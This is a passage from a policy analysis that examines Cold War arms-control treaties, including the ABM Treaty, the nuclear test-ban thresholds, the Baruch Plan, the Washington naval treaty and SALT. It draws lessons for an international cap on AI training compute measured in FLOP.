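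In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. The treaty allowed research on all of these, but SDI's managers would eventually need to test them in space, which Article V appeared to forbid.

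On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed both sides to develop and test defenses based on new physical concepts. Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* describes this as a new interpretation. It became known as the broad interpretation, and the older one as the narrow or traditional interpretation.

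Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad interpretation after a two-and-a-half-week study. He said that Article II covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, so Article V's ban on systems in space did not apply to lasers. Agreed Statement D referred to new systems that either side might create. In his view, the negotiators would not have needed that statement if the treaty already banned the new technologies. He also argued that creating a system must include developing and testing it, and that Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to restrict future systems.

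Defenders of the traditional interpretation answered that the word "currently" in Article II showed that the three components were only examples. Agreed Statement D concerned fixed land-based systems, which both sides could develop and test but not deploy, so it did not weaken the ban on systems in space.

The negotiating record strongly supports this view. In September 1971 an American delegate asked Viktor Karpov, his Soviet counterpart, whether the proposed text of Article V covered any type of present or future component, and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer thought Karpov might have meant only improved interceptors and radars. But in December the American delegate Raymond Garthoff proposed the words "currently consisting of" and pointed out that there could be future systems. Burr reproduces a January 1972 conversation in which a Soviet delegate said his side had entirely accepted the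 American position on future systems, except that it would be in a joint statement and not in the treaty.

Much of this record consists of American notes, so it is not neutral, but it shows that the American negotiators sought the restriction and believed they had obtained it. For the next thirteen years, both governments acted as if the treaty contained it.

Supporters of SDI objected that the narrow interpretation of the treaty held the program back. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a statement in the Congressional Record of May 1987, complained that it would turn SDI into an endless, wasteful research program and eventually stifle it. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that, while the administration followed the narrow interpretation, SDI had consisted mainly of conceptual designs and laboratory testing, with some field tests of fixed, land-based systems. These supporters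 wanted the broad interpretation, so they had a reason to stress the treaty's restrictions. Still, their complaints are good evidence that Article V was restricting a real program.

Sam Nunn, a conservative Democratic senator from Georgia who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was the most effective opponent of the broad interpretation. He and three colleagues spent months persuading the administration to give the Senate the secret negotiating record (Frye, 1986, *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*). Nunn studied it and concluded in 1987 that Sofaer's analysis contained serious errors. Sofaer had already withdrawn his claim that the Senate's 1972 hearings supported him.

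Nunn also warned that if the White House held to its position, he would demand the entire negotiating record of a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles before supporting it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. The Associated Press reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the reinterpretation in a separate 106-page report. Reagan continued to claim the right to broader tests but said he would not use it for the time being. At the end of 1987 Congress limited SDI testing to what the traditional interpretation allowed, and it renewed the restriction in later years. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional interpretation in 1993.

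The treaty survived this challenge mainly because Congress controlled the money and the Senate insisted on its role in approving treaties. The Soviet Union had no comparable legislature. An American president who tried to reinterpret an AI training limit could face similar opposition at home, but a Chinese leader who did so probably would not. Negotiators could reduce the risk of reinterpretation by stating plainly whether a limit covers training methods not yet invented.

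### A forbidden radar and a blurred line

American officials disclosed in mid-1983 that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Article VI required early-warning radars to stand along the edge of the country and face outward, but this one stood far inland and did not face outward. The Reagan administration declared it a violation in January 1984. Soviet officials said they had built it to track objects in space, which the radar rules exempted.

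The argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted until 1989, when the Soviet Union offered to dismantle it without conditions and then admitted that it was a violation. The radar would have guided interceptors poorly, so it probably gave the Soviet Union little help toward a national defense. American intelligence found it before it was finished, whereas the Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for two decades. But satellite images couldn't show what the radar was for. A training limit with exceptions for harmless purposes would have the same problem, because a ministry could describe a forbidden run as medical or safety research.

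When the United States modernized early-warning radars in Greenland and England, Soviet officials complained that the treaty barred it from putting new radars of that kind outside its own territory. American officials replied that they were only upgrading old ones.

Another problem emerged in the 1990s as armies improved their theater missile defenses, which are designed to stop shorter-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the ABM Treaty permitted these defenses but drew no precise line between them and defenses against long-range missiles. A faster interceptor with better radar might be able to stop both kinds of missile.

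In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics agreed to distinguish theater defenses from the strategic defenses the treaty limited, mainly by the targets used in tests. The parties could not test a theater interceptor against a missile that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometers. Warheads from intercontinental missiles are faster, arriving at about 7 kilometers per second. Systems whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second would comply if they met the limits on targets. The same limits applied to systems with faster interceptors, but the parties did not agree that meeting them was enough to comply. They also banned theater interceptors in space.

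Critics in Congress thought these agreements would preserve an outdated treaty and make it harder to negotiate the changes a national defense might need. Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, so they never took effect. The original line between two kinds of missile defense had depended on a clear technical gap, which twenty-five years of improvement had narrowed. A FLOP ceiling would face the same problem much sooner if training methods kept improving at their recent pace.

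### Withdrawal and the plans since 2025

By the late 1990s, many American officials were more worried about a few missiles from North Korea or Iraq than about a Russian attack. Neither country was a party to the treaty, and mutual vulnerability between the United States and Russia did nothing to deter them. The Clinton administration planned a limited national missile defense, and the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on whether the plan might conflict with the treaty.

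President George W. Bush did not try to revive the broad interpretation. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, acknowledged that the treaty prohibited almost all tests of systems that weren't based on the ground. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed tests that could have violated the treaty. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December, and it took effect on June 13, 2002. This open withdrawal complied with the treaty, and Russia had no power to prevent it.

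A training limit would have a similar weakness if it bound only the United States and China. A rival outside the agreement could give either country a reason to leave, and six months' notice might be of little use to the other if the departing country's laboratories were ready to start a large run. The United States took years to build a missile defense after leaving the ABM Treaty, but a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the Scher draft's training cap in a few hours.

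In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Article I of the treaty had prohibited such a nationwide defense. The program, now called Golden Dome, would include interceptors in orbit. They would ram missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026).

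The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program would start with a much narrower aim. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September that its first stage, due by 2028, would protect against attacks from smaller hostile states and surprise strikes on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed energy, which includes lasers. Guetlein expects the program to cost $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fulfilled Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. He says outside estimates misunderstand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

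In August 2026 Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors, such as data links and propulsion. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The ABM Treaty would probably have allowed most of the ground tests as laboratory work, but it would have banned the flight tests. Lack of funding may now be a greater obstacle to the program than legal limits. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that the program's head expects it to end unless it receives more funding.

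### How much did the treaty hold back?

The treaty forced the United States to abandon a missile defense site it had begun building at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The Soviet Union never expanded its defenses beyond Moscow, although American intelligence reportedly expected it to have 8,000 to 10,000 launchers by 1980 without a treaty. That forecast may have been far too high, since Soviet construction had slowed before negotiations even started. The United States closed its one permitted site soon after completing it in 1975 because the protection wasn't worth the running costs, so it is hard to credit the treaty with preventing a larger American system.

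Article V had a clearer effect on testing. It limited much of SDI to laboratory research and led the Pentagon to postpone tests in 2001. Some of what it banned later proved feasible. In November 2020, an American destroyer shot down a target designed to imitate an intercontinental missile with a sea-launched interceptor. The treaty would have barred the Navy from developing that system for this purpose or carrying out the test.

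The end of the treaty did not, however, produce a shield against a major nuclear power. Fifteen years after leaving, the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had once allowed at a single site. They would still have violated Article I because they were meant to defend the whole country. Golden Dome's space-based interceptors could number in the thousands, but Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, notes that no such constellation exists yet. More than four decades after Reagan's speech and 24 years after the treaty ended, engineers still have not solved many of the cost and scale problems that made defenses unattractive in 1972.

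The treaty therefore delayed tests and stopped a few construction projects, but it mainly banned nationwide defenses, which neither side could have made effective against the other. That helps explain why Nixon could accept restrictions on future weapons over the objections of the Joint Chiefs. In 1971, Kissinger wanted to defer the question of restricting these weapons because they would not matter operationally until the 1980s. Once they began to look more promising, the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty.

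Governments would find a limit on AI harder to accept for the same reason. The Scher draft's cap is below the size of models that armed forces already use, and those forces have good reason to expect larger models to be more useful. The conditions of 1972 would recur only if officials expected little military benefit from a larger model, either because a rival could counter it cheaply or because nobody could control it.

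## What do nuclear test limits show about capping weapons development?

Countries with nuclear weapons accepted limits on testing them, even though these weapons had not disappointed them as missile defenses had disappointed the governments that agreed to limit those in 1972. Designers explode a new device to find out whether it works and how much energy it releases, so a limit on tests restricts a step in developing a weapon, as a training limit would. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. This numerical limit is the nearest precedent for a cap on training compute measured in FLOP.

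### Testing stops, then moves underground

In 1958 an international conference of experts outlined a system for monitoring a test ban, with 160 to 170 manned posts on land and ten ships. President Dwight Eisenhower then called for formal negotiations and announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, according to the US National Academies. The United States hurried to finish its tests before the halt, carrying out 13 in the last seven days of October, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* recounts.

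The moratorium stopped explosions but not weapons design. Livermore, the California laboratory that Edward Teller directed, kept developing several classes of weapon. It cut its testing staff from 350 to about 150. The main task of those who remained was to be ready to take measurements if testing resumed.

Negotiators disagreed first about whether to allow on-site inspections and then about how many to allow. In December 1959 Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb two months later. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest explosions in history, and the United States followed within two weeks. Soviet laboratories had presumably prepared the series while the moratorium was still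 in force. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that officials in Washington who wanted to test small battlefield weapons had also pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Public protest over the health effects of fallout had pushed governments toward it, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' group. The treaty ended experiments on how explosions in the air or in space affect radars and missiles, and it ruled out tests too large to contain underground. But it set no limit on the size or number of underground tests. The nuclear powers continued these intensively, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), written by a participant in the later threshold talks.

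The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty on four conditions: an active underground testing program, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries. They got all four, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

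### Why 150 kilotons?

Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the threshold treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. They had failed to agree on new missile limits and wanted something to show for their summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the United States raised its proposed limit. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived. Before the Soviet side could answer, Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, so he raised the offer.

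Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would disrupt the American weapons program least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large underground tests in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer hold them there, while the Soviet Union had an isolated test site in the Arctic.

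The treaty did not take effect until the spring of 1976. Both countries used the delay to test large warheads, and some American devices were two to seven times over the coming limit. Livermore's director later told Congress that these tests had produced enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and a new bomb. One type of Trident II warhead has a yield of about 475 kilotons, more than three times the treaty's limit. The ceiling ended full-power tests of the largest warheads, but it did not stop either country from deploying them.

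Smaller tests continued in large numbers. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same ceiling to explosions for digging canals or storing gas, because either country could otherwise have described a weapons test as engineering. It also capped groups of simultaneous explosions at 1,500 kilotons in total. The Scher draft similarly covers both civilian and military training runs, but it has no comparable cap on the combined total of several small runs.

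### How seismologists estimated the size of a test

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and distant stations record how strongly the ground moves. Seismologists average these readings into a magnitude and convert it to a yield with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

A and B are constants worked out from past explosions of known yield. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error in magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield, so seismologists state the uncertainty as a factor. In the 1970s American officials put it at a factor of 2, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

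Suppose American stations estimated a Soviet test at 160 kilotons, and the only error was random. A legal test of 140 kilotons and an illegal one of 180 would be about equally likely to produce that estimate. Reducing the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3 would hardly help, because both yields are well within that factor of 160. The table shows the chance that a single test would appear to break the limit, assuming that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

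| True yield (kilotons) | Chance of a reading above 150, factor-of-2 error | Chance of a reading above 150, factor-of-1.3 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 140 | 42% | 30% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 180 | 70% | 91% |
| 200 | 79% | 98% |
| 300 | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

Better instruments narrow the range around a limit where compliance is unclear, but they cannot eliminate it. The negotiators therefore included a provision, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, that excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

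Pentagon witnesses told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a cheat could not count on such an error. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of looking legal, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600. A 200-kiloton test had about one chance in five of looking legal, but the chance that five in a row would was roughly one in 2,500. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted this factor-of-2 uncertainty because they thought they would notice a sustained program of illegal tests and that a single undetected test would bring little military benefit.

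Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic waves. Two independent methods, each with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, give a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

### A wrong correction and a joint experiment

Averaging does not correct an error that shifts every reading in the same direction. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known of the problem since 1965, when they applied the Nevada formula to Longshot, an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, and got 300 kilotons.

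When the threshold treaty took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. With half the correction, Longshot would still have looked like a test of about 155 kilotons, so a country well within the limit would have appeared to break it.

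From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the test limit. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes these accusations to a failure to allow properly for differences between the US and Soviet test sites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration adopted a correction for these differences to avoid confronting Moscow, and that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit.

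The physical evidence favors Evernden and Marsh, since Longshot had revealed the error nine years before anyone signed the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still exceeded 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain. Both were involved in the issue themselves. Van der Vink had directed a congressional study that reached similar conclusions, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had installed seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

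President Reagan wanted yields measured on site. His administration favored CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten meters from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle the dispute. They planned one explosion at each country's test site, and both countries would measure each explosion.

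At the Nevada test in August 1988, CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. Soviet seismographs thousands of kilometers away put it at 140. American officials insisted that the true yield was below the limit, and the gap was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error. Washington had been treating this kind of ambiguous reading as evidence of Soviet cheating. After the second test, in Kazakhstan that September, the White House declared (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective.

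The experiments still broke the deadlock. In June 1990 the two governments signed new inspection rules that provided for measuring tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this was the first time the two countries had agreed to share data from their testing programs. The episode is an encouraging precedent for AI inspections because the weapons scientists who had the most to hide helped design the checks.

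Van der Vink and Paine think the long argument also served as a delaying tactic. CORRTEX needs a hole near a bomb whose location is already known, so it can't find secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX held off demands for such a ban. Opponents of a training limit could likewise stall by insisting on measuring FLOP more precisely than the agreement requires, even though a run 30 percent above the Scher draft's ceiling would hardly be more dangerous than one just below it.

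### What the weapons laboratories received for a complete ban

The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan refused, and the Soviets resumed testing in 1987. His administration and its successor held that further limits were against the national interest because new warhead designs needed tests. Congress overruled them in September 1992 by imposing a nine-month moratorium. It then allowed up to 15 more tests, mostly to improve safety, and ordered an end to testing after 1996 unless another country continued. President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium, and the laboratories never conducted the 15 tests.

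Laboratory and defense officials still had to accept a permanent ban. Some wanted an exception for explosions of up to about 500 tons, but in August 1995 Clinton decided on a limit of zero. In return he promised the laboratories a program, stockpile stewardship, to keep old warheads reliable without exploding them. It paid for powerful lasers, X-ray machines and a new generation of supercomputers. One of these supercomputers, at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second. Clinton also promised to keep the Nevada site ready, and said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential type of warhead.

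France and China each completed a last series of tests before accepting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because critics doubted that stewardship would work and that anyone could detect very small tests.

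The ban has still stopped much more military work than the 150-kiloton ceiling did. None of the five original nuclear powers has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1996, so none can fully test a radically new warhead. Their laboratories continue to refurbish old designs, run simulations, and conduct subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed the ban, have all tested since 1996.

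### The test ban since 2023

President Putin signed a law in November 2023 that withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Fortune (2025) reported that days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said the tests would involve "noncritical explosions", which test parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. CNN found confusion inside the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, and reported that officials there planned to discourage the White House from explosive nuclear tests.

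The weapons bureaucracy, which had once resisted a test ban, thus came to oppose ending it. Stewardship probably helped by giving the laboratories another way to do their work. Resuming tests would also be slow and might help rivals more than the United States. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests. Experts consulted for Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow and use their own tests to catch up.

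In February 2026 the United States accused a rival of cheating, as it had in the 1980s. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 seismic event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded and American officials consider a probable explosion (IBTimes UK, *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*). China denies the accusation. The Polish institute PISM (2026) thinks the dispute is hard to settle objectively, because years have passed and no international inspectors have visited the site.

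A limit of zero therefore also has a measurement problem, but at the smallest yields rather than around 150 kilotons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, thinks the treaty's monitoring network probably would not detect very low-yield experiments at the American and Russian test sites. Setting off a bomb inside a large cavity makes detection even harder because it muffles the seismic waves. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States blew up conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026 to learn how to recognize such a test. Similarly, a lower FLOP ceiling would leave less room for dangerous models but require inspectors to find much smaller training runs.

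The United States had by then raised its suspicions with China in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quoted The Wall Street Journal. In October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the US administration had taken no active steps toward explosive tests that year, though he believed it was still exploring them.

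### Kilotons and FLOP

A kiloton measures the energy an explosion releases, which is much of what a commander wants to know about a warhead. Training compute, measured in FLOP, is a less reliable indicator of what a model can do, because that also depends on data and algorithms.

Even the kiloton ceiling lost much of its military importance as missiles became more accurate. The yield needed to destroy a hardened missile silo rises roughly with the cube of the distance by which the warhead misses it. A warhead that lands half as far away needs about an eighth of the yield, so one of 150 kilotons can replace one of 1,200. Designers also got better at predicting a large warhead's yield from smaller tests. A fixed FLOP ceiling would probably lose its effect faster, because the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year, according to a figure Scher and colleagues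 cite.

A FLOP ceiling would be easier to obey precisely than a limit on nuclear yield. Nobody knows the exact yield of a nuclear device until it explodes, but operators can count a training run's operations over hours or weeks and stop at the limit. A treaty on training would therefore have little need to excuse accidental breaches. Outsiders, however, would need access to the computers or their records, because a training run produces no signal like the seismic waves that let them estimate a nuclear test's yield from abroad.

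The larger difference for a defense ministry is that a training run produces the model itself, while a nuclear test destroys the device and leaves data. Engineers can use that data to build warheads that no treaty on testing forbids. The United States could deploy a 475-kiloton warhead under a 150-kiloton testing limit, whereas a ministry can't deploy a model that nobody has been allowed to train. A FLOP ceiling would therefore restrict armed forces more than the threshold treaty did, and they would have more reason to oppose it.

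Military powers would also have a strong incentive to train as much as possible before a limit took effect, just as the nuclear powers increased their testing ahead of limits in 1958, from 1974 to 1976, and in 1995 and 1996. Because the Scher draft lets states keep existing models, a long delay between signature and enforcement could leave them with much stronger models. Negotiators could prevent this by starting the limit on the day of signature.

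Compensating the laboratories would also be harder. Governments persuaded weapons scientists to give up test explosions partly by buying them computers, but a training limit restricts what laboratories may do with computers. El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, can perform about 1.7 × 10^18 high-precision operations per second. At that rate it would reach 10^24 operations in a week, and it would be faster at the lower precision used for AI training. Under the Scher draft, Livermore could still simulate warheads on it, but only with monitoring to show that it was not training a large model. A government could offer its AI laboratories more money to test, secure and apply their existing models, but it could not give them a simulation of the larger model they had given up, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do without training it.

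## Will leading and trailing powers accept equal limits?

Two governments negotiating a training limit will rarely start at the same level. Suppose one country has trained models with up to 10^26 FLOP and its rival has reached 3 × 10^25. Freezing each country at its own level would keep the rival behind for as long as the agreement lasts. A single ceiling of 10^26 would hold the leader at its current level while the rival catches up.

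The Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute that each of these countries has already used for a single model. Both could keep their existing models, so the leader would go on using the better one, and the rival could complain that the treaty had made the gap permanent. The leader would also object, because it could no longer extend its lead. Scher and colleagues list ceding the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

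Governments also compare a limit with what they expect to happen without one. Whether a power leads or trails, it has more reason to sign if it expects its relative position to worsen, and more reason to wait if it expects to gain. If the leader expects to widen its lead while the trailing power expects to catch up, one of them must be wrong, but there may still be no terms that suit them both.

### The Baruch Plan

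In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could protect the country from the arms race that would follow.

Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the American offer to the United Nations that June in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). A new international authority would control the world's uranium and manage every plant that could make dangerous amounts of bomb material. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

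Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and only then consider how to check compliance. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the six months that followed as a debate in name only.

Each side had proposed the order of inspection and disarmament that suited it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm based on a Soviet promise, while it was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and relying on the bomb to offset the Soviet army.

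The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building one, so a fairer sequence might have made no difference. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

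### Battleships at 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more battleships, although their economies were struggling. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building, scrap many existing ships and fix their battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

The resulting treaty (FCDO, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each. Japan was allowed 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American total, but its naval planners had wanted 70 percent. That would have given them another 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

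Japan accepted the lower figure in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific, which its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had asked for. Without forward bases, an American fleet would arrive in Japanese waters weaker, so Japan would need fewer ships to meet it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American codebreakers had read Japanese cables that confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would require in return for accepting 60 percent.

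The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō saw limits could help the weaker side, because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan. The United States could have outbuilt Japan in an open race. President Warren Harding had planned to negotiate patiently at first and then tell the others, "God damn you, it's a race!"

Another Japanese admiral, Katō Kanji, never accepted the ratio and spent the next decade organizing opposition to it. A 1930 conference in London extended limits to smaller warships. Japan got almost 70 percent of the American total in these ships, but only slightly more than 60 percent in the heavy cruisers that both navies valued most. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race and pushed the treaty through with the emperor's help. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and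 he died after months of illness.

In December 1934 Japan notified the United States that it would end the Washington treaty (State Department, *Statement by the Secretary of State*, 1934). Japan now demanded full parity. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936. By then the ratio had become a measure of national standing, so 60 percent was hard to defend in Tokyo whatever its military merits.

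The ratio held for more than a decade because Japan received a military concession in return for its lower number and expected to do worse without a treaty. It failed once admirals who rejected both reasons took control of the navy. A Chinese government might accept a similar bargain on AI, but its successors might resent its lower limit even if the balance of power had not changed.

### Unequal launchers and the demand for equality

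In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a companion agreement to the ABM Treaty. It froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years and allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. The launcher limits in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the warhead estimates come from Kieninger (2016), *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

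| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Total launchers | 1,764 | 2,568 |
| Missile warheads, 1972 (no limit) | About 5,900 | About 3,700 |

The SALT agreement allowed the Soviet Union 46 percent more launchers than the United States, but the United States had about 60 percent more warheads because it had learned to put several on each missile. Its missiles were also more accurate, and it had more heavy bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) argued that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway, while the Soviet Union had been adding them. The freeze therefore stopped only a Soviet program.

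This bargain was reasonable but hard to explain. Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, predicted that only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans would accept the argument. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, secured an amendment asking the president to ensure that no future treaty gave the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

American negotiators then had to decide what equality meant. *SALT II*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, reports that Kissinger listed four possible meanings: equal ability to strike first, equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or equal ability to destroy the other society. Defense Secretary Schlesinger wanted equality in throw weight, the load a missile can carry, because Soviet missiles were much larger.

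President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Two years earlier, American officials had put the existing totals at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union, so the ceiling fell between them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal limits, but critics in the broadcast *The United States and SALT* (1979) still said it favored Moscow and failed Jackson's test. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

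An AI treaty could set an equal limit on training runs and still leave two countries with very different numbers of chips, and therefore of AI agents at work. Equal numbers of chips would favor the country with better models. Legislators may reject a sensible exchange of one advantage for another if the headline number makes their own side look inferior.

### The warheads Washington chose not to limit

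SALT I did not limit the technology in which the United States led, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to destroy a silo. An attacker with one warhead per missile would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's 1,000. With three warheads per missile, it would need only 667, so it would gain by striking first.

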